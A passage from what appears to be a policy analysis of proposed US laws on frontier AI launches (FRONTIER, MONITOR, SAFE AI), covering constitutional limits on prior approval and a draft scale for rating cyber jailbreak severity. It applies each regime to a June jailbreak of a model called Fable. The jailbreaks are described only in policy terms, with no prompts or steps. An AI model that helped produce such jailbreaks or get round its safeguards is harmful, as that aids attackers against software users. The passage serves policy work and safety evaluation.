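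The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December, goes further than FRONTIER, which would let a developer launch a model unless the Secretary finds a danger. MONITOR would require the regulator's approval before a developer could launch an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. It would also rely on independent verifiers.

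The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

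*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes giving Commerce "targeted emergency authority" to address serious and immediate dangers. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. AISI saw models go from being able to hack a small, weakly defended network to being able to hack a hardened one in under eight months, so evaluators hired under the act might start work two or three model generations late.

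The bills also differ on whether the government or private firms should do the testing. Private verifiers can grow with the industry, but they have a conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays them. Government evaluators avoid that conflict but need staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one plan for federal testing, says a testing requirement works only as well as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, provided that Congress funds the testers.

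In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and, unlike the three bills, override state laws. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require developers to be able to shut their systems down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, says that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. That describes the legal problem well, but Anthropic was already technically able to shut its models down, since it turned both off within hours.

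### Constitutional limits on prior approval

A president who wants to require approval for new models needs a statute, because the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. The statute would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak.

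It is uncertain how far the law on prior restraint applies to AI, since a model's weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than its answers. If a court did treat an approval requirement for models as a prior restraint, it would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and prove its case there, and that the court must rule promptly.

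The July version of FRONTIER has some of these protections, including fixed time limits and a burden of proof on the Secretary, although the developer has to request the hearing. An approval system like MONITOR's would be harder to justify, because it would hold back every model, even harmless ones, until the regulator approved it. It would need a short deadline for decisions, and probably a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it.

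Blocking a model because it can break into hospital computer systems is much easier to defend than blocking it because the regulator dislikes its political answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could use its control over launches to extract concessions that restrict speech. A statute can reduce that danger by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and requiring written reasons, neither of which the current system does in public.

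### A common scale for jailbreaks

Whichever law applies, officials and developers could also agree on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. After Fable returned in July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

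A scorer rates a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. For example, someone might post a prompt on a public forum that anyone can paste into a model to get expert-quality exploits for almost every kind of software flaw.

| Criterion | What it measures | Score for the forum prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest if no public tool does as well, zero if free models do |
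| Breadth | How many kinds of target and attack it works on | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Highest |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Highest, since it is public |

If no public tool can write such exploits, the prompt gets the highest score on every criterion and is rated CJS-4. If free models already write them equally well, the capability gain is zero and the same prompt is rated CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would be.

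Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that finds it today gives an attacker no advantage.

Measuring gain this way is right for deciding whether one model makes things worse. But scores fall whenever a rival launches a powerful model without safeguards, even though the total danger rises. A regulator that looked only at the scale would worry less as attackers' free tools improved.

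A scorer can raise the final level above the one the total gives, but can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or because no quick fix exists. This rule prevents a developer from arguing a high score down afterwards, but it doesn't help if the developer gives low scores to begin with.

Nobody involved is a neutral scorer. The developer knows its model best but wants a low score, while a researcher who reports a jailbreak wants a high one and may work for a competitor. CAISI has relevant experience but belongs to the department that would impose a restriction. Automated scoring isn't reliable enough yet to solve this problem, since the AI judge that Riegler and colleagues tested counted refusals as successful attacks.

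In one workable arrangement, the developer would propose scores within a few days, and an outside tester would repeat the work on an agreed list of rival models. The tester's scores would count, and the tester would publish them with the list. This would draw on the developer's expertise while leaving the decision to someone else.

A separate body should also decide the consequences of each level, which the draft scale leaves out, because developers have an interest in keeping them mild. In October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous launch harder to stop than it is now. That is one critic's reading, but other AI safety advocates also objected. Legislators can use Anthropic's four criteria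 even if they reject its view of what should follow from them.

### The June jailbreak under each rule

The options differ most clearly in how they would have handled the Amazon researchers' report. The comparison below uses FRONTIER to represent the three bills because its July text specifies deadlines and appeals.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal | Foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
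| June executive order | Score on a classified benchmark | NSA, then officials and the developer together | Up to 30 days of government access, no limit on the partner stage | None in the order | Depends on who becomes a trusted partner |
| 0Y521 export control | Published technical threshold | BIS | One year unless extended | Licence application, limited court review | Covers weights sent abroad, except to Canada, but probably not prompts |
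| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, or 90 for a final order | Hearing, then federal courts | Same as for Americans |
| Anthropic's draft scale | A reported jailbreak | Not settled | None | None | Nationality plays no part |

The executive order would probably have changed little. Its framework wasn't ready until August, and its procedure covers the weeks before a launch, whereas the Amazon report came afterwards. An earlier start might not have helped either. Anthropic says the US government was among those who tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the Amazon technique still got past them. Officials would then have had to persuade Anthropic or use the export rules, as they did.

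If an export control had already been published, the dispute would have come before 9 June and would not have been about the jailbreak. If the control covered only weights, Fable would have stayed online for everyone, though Anthropic might have needed licences for some of its foreign staff. If BIS had extended it to remote use, Anthropic would have had to check nationalities from the first day or launch only to Americans. A lawyer in Toronto could have kept her access either way, because the category exempts Canada. A Russian citizen working in her office might have lost access.

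Under the July text of FRONTIER, Commerce would have struggled to justify an order. It would have had to find a present or impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and that risk had to come from help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic found in tests that weaker public models could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown. Officials might still have issued a provisional order that Friday, before anyone had run those tests, if they believed the danger was too imminent to give notice first.

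The 45-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days. But Commerce would have had to write down what Anthropic must fix and defend its evidence at a hearing. Officials could also have chosen a narrower restriction, such as making Fable refuse to look for flaws until Anthropic had trained its new classifier. That would have covered American attackers as well as foreign ones, without affecting the lawyer's contract work.

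MONITOR would have required approval for Fable before its launch. The testers could have missed the Amazon technique, as others did, so the regulator would still have needed a procedure for jailbreaks found after approval. But officials who had approved the safeguards a few days earlier would have found it harder to call Anthropic reckless for relying on them.

The effect of SAFE depends on its start date. If Congress had passed it in January 2026, only the emergency power would have been in force by June, and the outcome could have been much the same. If government evaluators had already been working inside Anthropic, they could have rerun the Amazon prompts on Fable and on weaker models, perhaps over that first weekend, and the government would not have had to rely on a verbal account of the jailbreak or on the company's own comparison.

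On Anthropic's draft scale, the Amazon jailbreak scores CJS-0 if the company's comparison tests are right, because it adds no capability. Commerce could have replied that the technique might have led to flaws no other model could find. An outside tester could have checked that by running the technique on new code and giving the same code to rival models. If only Fable had found serious flaws, the score would have risen, and officials would have had published evidence for a restriction.
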